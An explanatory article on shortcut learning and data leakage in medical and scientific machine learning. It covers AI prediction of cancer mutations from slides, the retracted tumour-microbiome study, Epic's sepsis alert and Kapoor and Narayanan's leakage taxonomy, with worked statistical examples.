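Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, studied this problem in 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial (womb lining) cancer. They conclude that models trained to find one mutation in tissue images learn a mixture of related signals and cannot yet replace molecular tests. Their main evidence is that accuracy falls when they test a model only on similar patients. This is a good reason to suspect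 this mixing, but the fall can have other causes.

### Slides, biomarkers and grades

To diagnose a cancer, a laboratory cuts a very thin slice of the tumour and stains it with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A pathologist then examines the slide under a microscope. A scanner can also turn the slide into a large digital image.

A biomarker is a measurable feature of the tumour that helps doctors choose a treatment or predict how the disease will develop. It can be a mutation in one gene, such as TP53 or BRAF, or a protein, such as the oestrogen receptor (ER) in breast cancer. Microsatellite instability (MSI) is a broader condition in which the cell can no longer repair certain copying errors, so small insertions and deletions build up in repetitive stretches of its DNA. Tumours without this defect are called microsatellite-stable.

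Biomarker tests take time, money and tissue, but nearly every cancer patient already has a stained slide. In *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, Jang, Yim and Lee (2026) found 110 studies that used AI to predict biomarkers from slides of just these cancers, 42 of which predicted MSI.

Pathologists also give many tumours a grade, which describes how abnormal the cells and their arrangement look. High-grade tumours look least like normal tissue and usually grow faster. Mutational burden is the number of mutations in a tumour's DNA, often given per million DNA letters.

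Mutations occur together for several reasons. Broken DNA repair produces many mutations, so tumours with MSI usually have a high mutational burden, and mutations in certain genes often appear together in them. Other genes don't follow this pattern. In colorectal cancer, TP53 and KRAS mutations are less common in tumours with MSI than in stable ones. Some mutations also help a tumour more when another is present, which is a form of epistasis. Mutations with similar effects tend not to occur together. KRAS and BRAF are part of the same growth signalling pathway, so few tumours have mutations in both, because the second adds little benefit.

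### How co-occurrence raises the score

In colorectal cancer, BRAF mutations are much more common in tumours with MSI. Suppose a hospital has 200 colorectal tumours:

| | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 20 | 20 |
| Stable | 10 | 150 |

The odds of a BRAF mutation are 20 to 20 among the MSI tumours and 10 to 150 among the stable ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 15. A ratio of 1 would mean the two features were unrelated, and a ratio below 1 would mean they occurred together less often than if they were unrelated.

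Dawood and colleagues calculated odds ratios for pairs of biomarkers and used Fisher's exact test to check whether each link could be due to chance. The test keeps the row and column totals fixed and calculates how often a table at least this uneven would occur if the two biomarkers were unrelated. For the invented hospital, that probability is less than one in a million. The researchers also corrected for the false positives that come from testing many pairs.

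A hypothetical model detects MSI perfectly but does not detect any effect of a BRAF mutation. If the hospital uses its output to predict BRAF mutations, the AUROC is 0.77, because the model gives a high score to 20 of the 30 mutated tumours but to only 20 of the 170 others. Within the MSI group and within the stable group, it gives every tumour the same score, so its AUROC in each group is 0.50.

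This is why evaluations are stratified, as in the chest X-ray study, which used stratification to separate out the effect of the hospital. Here, the tumours in each group share a biological feature, such as MSI status, grade or mutational burden.

### Scores within the groups

The researchers began with two types of model, CLAM and SlideGraph, which both divide a slide into small patches. CLAM learns how much weight to give each patch, while SlideGraph also uses the connections between neighbouring patches. The researchers later added TITAN, a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks). Its developers had trained it on 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports. The researchers used it to turn each slide into a list of numbers, then fitted a logistic regression to predict one biomarker at a time and a small neural network to predict several together.

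They trained the models on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, and used slides from another collection, CPTAC, for external testing. Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* contains their AUROCs for predicting TP53 mutations in endometrial cancer from TITAN's output:

| Model | Home collection, all grades | Home collection, high grade | Outside collection, all grades | Outside collection, high grade |
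|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Neural network, several biomarkers | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Both models did worse on high-grade tumours than on all tumours, in both the original collection and the outside one. Predicting several biomarkers together helped in the outside collection, but the gap between all tumours and high-grade ones remained. On tumours of all grades, the logistic regression's score fell from 0.83 in the original collection to 0.61 in the outside one, so most of its loss there did not come from selecting high-grade tumours.

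The result for another TP53 model was more dramatic. Its AUROC was 0.70 on high-grade endometrial tumours in the home collection but 0.36, worse than guessing, on those outside it. The researchers attribute the fall to grade, because TP53 mutations were more frequent in high-grade tumours in the home collection but less frequent in high-grade tumours outside it.

That explanation is incomplete, because if every tumour in the test is high grade, a model that uses only the grade gives them all the same score and has an AUROC of 0.50. To reach 0.36, a model has to rank unmutated tumours above mutated ones more often than not. It might use finer differences in abnormality whose relation to the mutation is reversed in the outside collection. Chance could also explain the score if the group is small. With ten mutated and ten unmutated tumours, a model that scored tumours at random would have an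 AUROC of 0.36 or lower about 15% of the time.

The problem extended beyond grade. AUROCs for BRAF dropped substantially when the researchers separated tumours by MSI status, and AUROCs for MSI dropped when they separated them by BRAF status. In breast cancer, the ER models did much worse on tumours with a CDH1 mutation, but these tumours are nearly always ER-positive, so that test had few ER-negative cases.

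### A permutation test by hand

A small group can have a low AUROC by chance, so the researchers used permutation tests to check whether a model's accuracy depended on a co-occurring feature. These tests compare the real group with random groups of the same size.

Suppose a model gives these scores for BRAF mutations in ten tumours:

| | MSI | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| BRAF mutated | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.20 |
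| BRAF not mutated | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.25, 0.10 |

Across all ten tumours, there are 25 ways to pair a mutated tumour with an unmutated one. The mutated tumour has the higher score in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.72. Among the stable tumours it has the higher score in only three of six pairs, for an AUROC of 0.50. One way to run the test is as follows:

1. Shuffle the labels "MSI" and "stable" among the five mutated tumours, and separately among the five unmutated ones. The group labelled "stable" then still has two mutated tumours and three unmutated ones, but chance decides which.
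2. Calculate the AUROC for this new group.
3. Repeat for many shuffles. With so few tumours, one can go through all 100 possible groups.
4. Count how often the AUROC is 0.50 or lower.

A random group would do this badly 25 times out of 100, so these ten tumours are weak evidence that the model's accuracy depends on MSI. With 100 tumours in the same pattern, a random group would do this badly no more than about once in a thousand shuffles, and chance would be a poor explanation.

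It is important to shuffle the labels separately within the mutated and unmutated tumours, because if the labels moved freely among all ten tumours, some random groups would contain more mutated tumours than the real one, and others might contain none and so have no AUROC.

A convincing result means that the model does worse in this group than in random groups with the same numbers of positive and negative cases, but it doesn't explain why. This group may contain only tumours that are hard to tell apart, while the random groups contain the full variety.

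### The reviewers' objections

One of the paper's three anonymous reviewers thought it should be required reading in the field once the researchers had fixed some problems. The other two had doubts about the scope of its conclusions.

One reviewer suspected that the results might be specific to the chosen models, and pointed to work by McCaw and colleagues that had predicted several biomarkers well. In response, the researchers added the TITAN experiments, which showed similar drops. They also replied that earlier studies had usually aimed for high overall accuracy without checking whether it held within groups. This is a good answer, because if such different models share a weakness, changing the algorithm probably won't fix it.

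Another reviewer worried about mixed populations, since the patients differed in many ways besides their mutations. The researchers replied that they had analysed each collection separately. They also compared breast cancer patients with and without each biomarker. The groups differed little in age or sex and at most moderately in race, but differed more in grade and tumour subtype. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the 717 White patients, the AUROC for ER was 0.85 overall and 0.66 in grade 1 tumours, so differences in race cannot explain that drop, although differences in tumour subtype still could.

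The same reviewer asked whether the models simply had too few training examples of each combination of mutations. The researchers answered that more data alone could not fully solve the problem, because it is impractical to collect examples of almost every plausible combination. They thus conceded part of the objection, since a model might separate BRAF mutations from MSI if it saw enough tumours with only one of them. But a hospital choosing a model today faces the same weakness whether the method or the shortage of data causes it.

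### Other reasons for a lower score

A model can do worse within a grade even if it uses a real effect of the mutation. Suppose that TP53 mutations make cell nuclei irregular, and that pathologists assign a high grade to tumours with irregular nuclei. A model measures only this irregularity, on a scale from 1 to 4:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 mutated | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
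| TP53 not mutated | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The AUROC is 0.75 for all 200 tumours. If levels 3 and 4 count as high grade, it falls to 0.62 within both the high-grade and low-grade groups. Each group has a narrower range of irregularity, so its tumours are harder to tell apart. The AUROC therefore falls as it would for a model that used a shortcut, even though this model uses none.

In this example, the mutation changes how the nuclei look, and their appearance determines the grade. Grade is therefore not a confounder, and holding it fixed removes part of the effect that the model should detect. If another process produced both the mutation and the high grade, grade would be a sign of that process, and a model that relied on grade would be using a shortcut. AUROC could drop by the same amount in both cases.

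Having fewer cases makes the score noisier, which a permutation test takes into account, but it can also make the model worse. The researchers trained a separate breast cancer model for each grade and found that the AUROC for TP53 fell from 0.84 for the combined model to about 0.73. But each of these models had fewer patients to learn from. A fairer comparison would also train a model on a random sample of the same size from all grades. If its AUROC also fell to about 0.73, the smaller training set would be enough to explain the drop.

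Researchers can identify a shortcut by looking for the mistakes it would cause. A model that uses MSI as a shortcut for predicting BRAF mutations should give high BRAF scores to MSI tumours without the mutation and low scores to stable tumours with it. Neither a narrow range nor a small sample would produce this pattern on its own. At the invented hospital with 200 tumours, researchers could compare the 10 stable tumours that have a BRAF mutation with the 20 MSI tumours that don't. A model that detects only MSI would rank every MSI tumour in this group above every stable one, giving an AUROC of 0 for BRAF mutation. A model that detects the mutation should have an AUROC well above 0.50.

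Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) sorted tumours in this way in *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*. They trained a model on 731 patients to predict many biomarkers at once, then tested it on 645 patients from two other studies. The model had an AUROC of 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF mutations. Its BRAF scores tended to follow its MSI scores and deviated from the tumours' true BRAF status in the two mismatched groups. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a lower AUROC alone.

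The model had some ability to predict other mutations in stable tumours, where Gustav and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.70. Their pathologists also noticed small clusters of cells at the tumour's edge that may be a sign of BRAF mutations. However, only 39 of the stable test tumours had a BRAF mutation, so it is hard to say how well the model can detect one without relying on MSI.

Leaving MSI out of the training labels made almost no difference. In one of the test studies, the AUROC for BRAF was 0.83 with MSI among the labels and 0.82 without it. Tumours with MSI often contain many immune cells and a lot of mucus, which are visible in the image whether or not MSI is a label. The model therefore still had other information to use, as the COVID-19 detectors did after their text markers were cropped off.

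Gustav and colleagues call the appearance associated with MSI "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder". MSI and BRAF mutations often belong to the same disease process, so this view is reasonable for a pathologist who wants to recognise that process. But a doctor who needs to know whether BRAF itself is mutated has to distinguish the mutation from MSI.

The case for a shortcut is weaker for TP53 and grade. The lower AUROC in the outside collection suggests a shortcut, because the mutation and grade were linked differently there, but the slides differed too. Sartori, Rollo and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting Mutational Signature Exposures from H&E Whole Slide Images* that the laboratories behind CPTAC used different staining and scanning methods from those behind The Cancer Genome Atlas. To separate these explanations, researchers could test whether a model trained on the original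 collection can still predict grade from the outside slides. If it can, but the TP53 model fails on the same slides, poor transfer between scanners is less likely to be the explanation.

### Comparison with grade alone

A simpler check compares an image model with one that uses only the tumour grade. For certain biomarkers, the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* reports scores of just over 80% for the image models and about 75% for grade alone. Pathologists already assess grade, so the extra computing adds only about five points.

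Even those five points need not come from anything specific to the mutation. In the invented TP53 example, a model given only whether a tumour is high or low grade has an AUROC of 0.70. The image model has 0.75 because it measures the same irregularity on four levels instead of two. This finer grading might still be useful, particularly where pathologists are scarce or disagree about grades, but it would not make the model a test for TP53 mutations.

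Newer models have higher overall scores. *Spatial Transcriptomics-Guided Alignment Enhances Molecular Profiling in Pathology Foundation Model* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.93) for predicting TP53 mutations from breast biopsies. Newer models may also recognise tumour grade better, so a higher score alone does not show that they have learned more about the mutation. Testing a grade-only model on the same biopsies would show how much the image adds beyond grade.

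Sartori and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for mutational signatures, the patterns that processes such as smoking or sunlight leave in a tumour's DNA. Some signatures are easy to guess from the type of cancer, as with melanomas, which usually have the pattern caused by ultraviolet light. A model could appear to detect these processes in an image when it had only recognised the organ.

They trained an image model on slides from 7,063 patients with 29 types of cancer and compared it with a model given only the cancer type. Each model predicted the three strongest signatures in a tumour. The image model did better on average in 19 of the 29 types, with its largest lead in colon cancer, where its share of correct signatures was 30 percentage points higher. Where it did worse, the gap was at most six points. The simpler model gives the same answer for every patient with the same type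 of cancer, so the image model's lead must come from differences between those patients, though these could still be differences in tumour grade.

The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. In 193 patients from CPTAC with five types of cancer, the image model beat the simpler one for glioblastoma (a brain cancer) and pancreatic cancer.

Simple baselines can also perform well outside pathology. An abstract for the Peer Review Congress, a conference on research quality, compared models for 607 disease outcomes. For most outcomes, a model using only demographic data came within 10% of the average AUROC of a model that also used molecular measurements.

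### Why the confusion matters for treatment

Doctors treat BRAF mutations and MSI with different drugs. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2026), has approved encorafenib, together with cetuximab and chemotherapy, for colorectal cancer that has spread and has the BRAF mutation V600E. In the trial behind the approval, patients on this combination survived for a median of 30.3 months, compared with 15.1 months on standard treatment. The FDA warns that encorafenib may promote the growth of tumours without a BRAF mutation.

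MSI makes a tumour a good candidate for immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack the cancer. ESMO's *FDA Approves Nivolumab with Ipilimumab for Unresectable or Metastatic MSI-H or dMMR* (2025) reports that the FDA approved a pair of immunotherapy drugs for advanced colorectal cancer with MSI. Some tumours have both MSI and a BRAF mutation, and researchers are testing immunotherapy combined with drugs that target the mutation.

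Suppose the invented hospital used its MSI detector to find BRAF mutations. It would flag 40 of the 200 tumours, and 20 of those would have no BRAF mutation. In the United States, a laboratory test should catch these errors before treatment, because encorafenib's approval requires an FDA-authorized test. But if the hospital tested only the flagged tumours, it would not find the 10 BRAF mutations among the stable ones. Those patients could miss a treatment that doubled median survival in the trial, and they are poor candidates for immunotherapy because their tumours are stable.

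One of the paper's reviewers asked why doctors would accept a model that is 90% accurate when they could order the real test. The researchers agreed that current models should not replace the test. They suggested using the models to decide which patients to test first, or to study old tissue samples when further testing is not feasible.

Such screening can work well for MSI, because MSI often changes a tumour's appearance. Jang and colleagues describe a 2022 system that could spare up to about 52% of patients a laboratory test while still catching 95% of MSI cases. For BRAF mutations, a hospital would need to check the misses among stable tumours separately. A hypothetical MSI detector that catches all 20 BRAF mutations in MSI tumours but none of the 10 in stable tumours still catches 67% overall.

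## Leakage in cancer microbe and sepsis models

The mutation models used real features of a tumour to predict the wrong thing. Leakage gives a model information it would not have in real use. It probably helped another group of models identify cancers from viruses that nobody had found in the samples. It also helped a hospital's sepsis alert, which scored well partly because doctors had already started treating the patients it flagged.

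### Microbes in tumours

A few microbes are known to cause cancer, such as the human papillomavirus (HPV) in the cervix. Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) searched for microbial DNA and RNA in 18,116 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, covering 33 types of cancer. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, they reported that 32 of the types had a distinctive mixture of microbes. Most of their models were 95% to 100% accurate, and some needed only blood. Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024) reports that other papers cited the work 610 times and that it was key to the founding of a company, Micronoma.

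A sequencing machine reads DNA in short fragments called reads. Nearly all the reads from a tumour are human, and the Atlas had already compared all the reads with a reference human genome. Poore and colleagues took the reads that did not match and compared them with a database of about 60,000 microbial genomes. For each sample, they counted the reads that seemed to come from each of 1,993 genera (groups of related species). They then adjusted the counts and trained their models on them.

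Gihawi, Ge and colleagues found errors in both the counting and the adjustment (*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, 2023). In the three cancer types they checked, the leftover reads still included an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample. Many bacterial genomes in public databases are unfinished drafts that contain stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. The database used to classify the reads did not include the human genome, so when human reads matched those stretches, the software assigned them to bacteria.

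Poore and colleagues counted 327,985 *Streptococcus* reads in one bladder tumour, while Gihawi and colleagues found one. To confirm the cause of the difference, Gihawi and colleagues compared the tumour's leftover reads with a database that contained only *Streptococcus* genomes, and got more than 1.4 million matches. About 98% of the matching reads also matched the human genome. When they added the human genome to the database, the *Streptococcus* count fell to 10,792.

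This error undermines the claim that the models detected microbes, but it does not fully explain their accuracy. If every tumour had the same surplus of human reads, the surplus would make the counts wrong but would not help a model tell cancer types apart.

### How zeros can carry the label

The adjustment, called normalisation, was supposed to make samples from different laboratories comparable. It also created artificial differences between samples, including in their values for *Hepandensovirus*, a virus that infects shrimp. Of the 17,625 samples in the dataset, 17,624 had no reads from this virus, and the other had two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, had the value 3.078874655. Only 77 other samples had a value that low. A model could therefore identify most of these cancers using low values for the virus, even though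 none of them had any reads from it. In one version of the data, this virus was the most important feature for recognising the cancer.

Four hypothetical tumours, each with a count of zero for the same virus, show how zeros can become informative. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the analyst adds 1 to each count, divides by the sample's total microbial reads and takes the base-10 logarithm.

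| Cancer | Laboratory | Virus reads | Total microbial reads | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adrenal | A | 0 | 1,000 | −3.00 |
| Adrenal | A | 0 | 1,200 | −3.08 |
| Breast | B | 0 | 10,000 | −4.00 |
| Breast | B | 0 | 12,000 | −4.08 |

Labelling every value above −3.5 "adrenal" classifies all four correctly, using information that comes from the totals. If laboratory A produced fewer reads per sample, the adjusted value shows which laboratory a sample came from, and therefore which cancer it is.

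The real normalisation was more complicated, but laboratory and cancer type were linked in a similar way. According to the review *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, the data for ten tumour types, including adrenocortical carcinoma, came only from the University of North Carolina. Correcting for the sequencing centre could therefore give a cancer its own characteristic values, even if the program had no cancer labels. Gihawi and colleagues could compare the data before and after the adjustment, but did not know exactly where the adjustment had gone wrong.

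They tested how well models could identify cancer types from the normalised values alone. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero, replaced the zeros with the normalised values, and trained new models with the original code. Across 32 cancer types, the median model recognised 94% of the tumours of its type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Fourteen of these models were at least as accurate as the published ones.

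### The defence and the retraction

The original team and several new colleagues replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024) that the normalisation program had never received the cancer types. They also trained models separately on the samples from each sequencing centre, so that differences between centres could not improve the predictions. Models trained on raw counts predicted the type of cancer about as well as models trained on normalised counts, and both relied on similar genera.

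That is good evidence against the claim that normalisation produced all of the accuracy. It is weaker evidence for a microbial signal, because the raw counts still included human reads. Contamination could also differ between cancers within a centre, for example if staff processed them at different times.

Sepich-Poore and colleagues also replied to the charge of contamination. They found human DNA in only about 1% of the genomes in their databases, and removing the affected genera made little difference to most of their models. But a low percentage is not very reassuring. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* that some human sequences occur many times in the genome, so a bacterial genome contaminated with just one of them can match tens or hundreds of thousands of human reads. The search for contaminated genomes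 was also incomplete. In one of the two original databases, the first tool found 114, while a more sensitive tool that the team developed found 229.

The team also argued that the critics had used a more complete human genome that did not exist in 2020. This helps excuse the original mistake, but it doesn't make the old counts more accurate. When the team reprocessed the data with the newer genome and the critics' database, they still found differences between cancer types.

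Two members of the team later challenged the argument about zeros. Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, used a common adjustment called the centred log-ratio. It compares the share $x_j$ of each microbe with $g(x)$, the geometric mean of all the shares in the same sample:

$$\text{clr}(x_j) = \log\frac{x_j}{g(x)}.$$

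They simulated 50 positive and 50 negative samples. One microbe was absent from all of them, and the positive samples contained more kinds of other microbes. After they added one millionth to every share, the absent microbe had a median value of −9.8 in the positive samples and −6.8 in the negative ones, and the two groups' values did not overlap. The formula uses only one sample at a time and no labels, so nothing had leaked. Similarly, the adjusted values for the four invented tumours would be legitimate evidence if adrenal tumours really contained fewer microbes.

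Austin and Korem showed that this formula could also separate the groups in three of the four examples that Gihawi and colleagues had highlighted, but they did not claim that the original study was sound. In *Reply to Austin and Korem*, Salzberg (2025) called their argument a straw man because he and his fellow critics had described two major errors and had not relied on the zeros alone.

Austin and Korem are right that informative zeros do not prove leakage. But they attributed the separation to differences in microbial diversity, which they calculated from the original raw counts. Most of those counts were far too high, so the differences may not reflect real microbes.

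*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. According to the notice, which Retraction Watch reprints, expert reviewers had confirmed problems with some findings, and the corresponding conclusions were "no longer supported". Rob Knight, who led the study, said the retraction was warranted but the major conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin had built on the data, and in *Retraction Note* they withdrew their paper on predicting cancer survival and drug response because they could not reproduce their results with an updated method.

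Ge and colleagues later examined all 5,734 whole-genome samples then in the Atlas, from 25 types of cancer. Half of the earlier counts that they compared were at least 56 times too high. Their method did detect HPV, a known cause of cancer, with more than 1,000 reads from some strain in 50 of 64 cervical tumours. But they found no evidence of a community of microbes in any type of cancer.

Individual bacterial species may still affect cancer. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* reports that many published links between bacteria and tumours are unreliable, but that *Streptococcus anginosus* made oral cancer cells grow faster in the laboratory.

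### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to identify patients before they become seriously ill. Epic, which makes medical records software, developed a model that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The model is a logistic regression, and its inputs include the antibiotics that doctors order.

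*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the results differed from Epic's partly because Epic had used billing codes to define sepsis.

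Even this test counted some scores from after doctors had begun to act. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore tested the same model with successively earlier cut-offs. They used 77,582 hospital stays, of which 4.9% involved sepsis, and took each patient's highest score before the cut-off. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since any of these can mean that a doctor suspects sepsis.

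| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC of 0.87 does not show that the model gives early warning, because it includes predictions made after patients already had sepsis. At the earliest cut-off, the model did no better than guessing, and only 5% of its alerts were correct, about the same as picking patients at random. The AUROC was 0.53 with blood cultures alone as the cut-off and 0.61 with fluids alone, the latter barely lower than before.

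This pattern is consistent with the model having relied on doctors' judgement. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered one of the four treatments or tests before the patient met the formal criteria. But an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information. The typical record contained 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria.

To separate these explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no current orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the last two cut-offs, while the AUROC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So about 0.09 of the 0.15 drop might have occurred even without information from doctors' orders. The remaining 0.06 is evidence that Epic's model used doctors' suspicions, though it is a rough estimate from one hospital.

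The orders were already in the records when the model made its predictions, so whether this counts as leakage depends on what the model is for. If a hospital wants an alert to prompt a doctor's first order, a score that relies on that order comes too late. In the pneumonia records, treatment made sick patients look safe, whereas here the decision to treat helped the model identify them.

Even a model that predicts when a patient will meet the formal criteria for sepsis can alert clinicians too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. A model that gave one hour's warning of the patient meeting that definition would therefore alert them six hours after they would have started treatment.

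Epic's spokesperson replied that other organisations had found benefits for patients when they used the model in different workflows, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic has since released a second version of the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that this version had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 in four American health systems, but raised many alerts, of which only a small share were correct.

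The result also depends on what one counts as a prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that the second version had an AUROC of 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. Doctors see the scores one at a time and cannot know which will be the highest, so the lower figure is closer to their experience. Neither way of counting shows whether the new version warns doctors before they suspect sepsis. To test that, researchers need to use only the scores from before the first order, as Kamran and colleagues did.

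### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leakage into eight kinds.

| Kind of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score the model on its own training cases |
| Processing before the split | They use all the cases to fill in missing values |
| Feature selection before the split | They use all the patients to find the genes that best predict a disease |
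| Duplicates | The same X-ray is in both the training and the test data |
| Illegitimate features | A model for diagnosing high blood pressure uses prescriptions for blood pressure drugs |
| Temporal leakage | A forecasting model trains on data from after the events in its test |
| Related cases | One patient's slides are in both the training and the test data |
| Biased test sample | Researchers leave out borderline cases of autism, which are the hardest to diagnose |

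The first four are failures to keep the test data separate. In the last three, the test data differ from the cases that the scientific claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly enough to include the pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues tested at other hospitals, whose main problem was a shortcut.

By this scheme, a blood culture is an illegitimate feature for a model meant to detect sepsis before doctors do. If normalisation added information about cancer types to the microbe data, that counts as leakage from processing the data before the split. Counting human reads as bacteria was a measurement error, which can ruin a study even without leakage.

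Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 paper counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Their latest count, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. They compiled it from 41 papers that reported such errors. One of these examined 171 studies that used machine learning in law and found problems in 156. The total is a poor measure of how common leakage is across science, because it covers only cases where somebody looked for it and found it. On their blog, Kapoor and Narayanan write that the number of affected papers is probably "a vast underestimate" (AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*). They also note that leakage does not prove a paper's conclusion false.

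### Civil war prediction

Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars to see whether leakage can change a conclusion. Political scientists had long used logistic regression with variables such as poverty and national income. Some newer papers reported that complex models, such as random forests, were far more accurate.

They found 12 papers on predicting civil wars that used a separate test set and shared all their code and data. Four contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. One team filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Two others misused a dataset with values already filled in. The fourth used variables that stood in for the outcome.

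Filling in missing values can reveal the outcome a model is meant to predict. Suppose a program replaces a missing income figure with the average for countries that had the same outcome, which is $1,000 for countries at war and $5,000 for countries at peace. A random forest can learn that a figure of exactly $1,000 means war, much as a model could recognise adrenal cancer from the value 3.078874655. A logistic regression gives income only one weight, so it can't isolate an exact value as easily, and the leak helps it less than it helps the more complex random forest.

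After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their advantage in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The published evidence that complex models helped to predict civil wars was wrong, though this doesn't prove that they never can.

A small test set can also leave a model's accuracy uncertain, even after leakage is corrected. Another of the 12 papers reported an AUROC of 0.85 from a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than the models it was compared with.

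### Splitting the data

The most basic precaution is to split the data before doing anything else with it. The researcher then uses only the training cases to calculate averages for filling in missing values, choose the features and fit any normalisation, and applies the results to the test cases.

Suppose a researcher has 20 patients and 1,000 yes-or-no features, each set by a coin flip. About six of the features will match the diagnosis for at least 16 patients by luck. If she chooses those six using all the patients and then splits the data into training and test sets, they will match the diagnosis for about 80% of the test patients. If she splits the data first and chooses features using only the training patients, they will match for about half of the test patients, as expected by chance.

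Splitting the data first does not remove a feature that reveals the answer in every case, such as the order for a blood culture. It would not have helped with the four invented tumours either, because the adjustment used only one tumour at a time and the same laboratory difference would appear in both the training and the test data.

When one patient supplies several images or hospital stays, researchers should put all of them on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the model can recognise the patient instead of the disease. This works only if the researchers know how cases are related. Samples from different patients may also share a signal because they come from the same laboratory. Austin and Korem recommend testing across batches, for example by training on some sequencing centres and testing on others. If all the samples of a cancer come from one centre, this test is impossible because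 either the training set or the test set will have no cases of it.

For forecasts, the test cases should come from a later period than the training cases, so that the model can't learn from the future. But a model trained on sepsis patients from 2018 and tested on those from 2020 could still use blood cultures in both years. Researchers also need to cut off each patient's record before the event the prediction is meant to precede. Even then, the remaining record may contain signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, such as a request for more frequent temperature checks made before ordering any of the four treatments or tests.

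### Shuffling the labels

A negative control is a test in which a sound method should find nothing. For example, researchers can randomly shuffle the diagnoses among patients and repeat the analysis. If the model still predicts the shuffled diagnoses, information about them has leaked into the analysis.

Shuffling the diagnoses exposes the leak only if the researcher with the coin-flip features does it before choosing features. She will then find about six that match the new labels and again get about 80% accuracy. If she shuffles the diagnoses but keeps the features she has already chosen, accuracy falls to about 50%, and her faulty method looks sound.

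Sepich-Poore and colleagues reported that their models failed on scrambled labels, as they should. They describe this control as a repeat of the machine-learning step. If they didn't also repeat the normalisation, the control could not show whether normalisation had added the cancer type to the data. Austin and Korem therefore recommend shuffling the labels before any normalisation.

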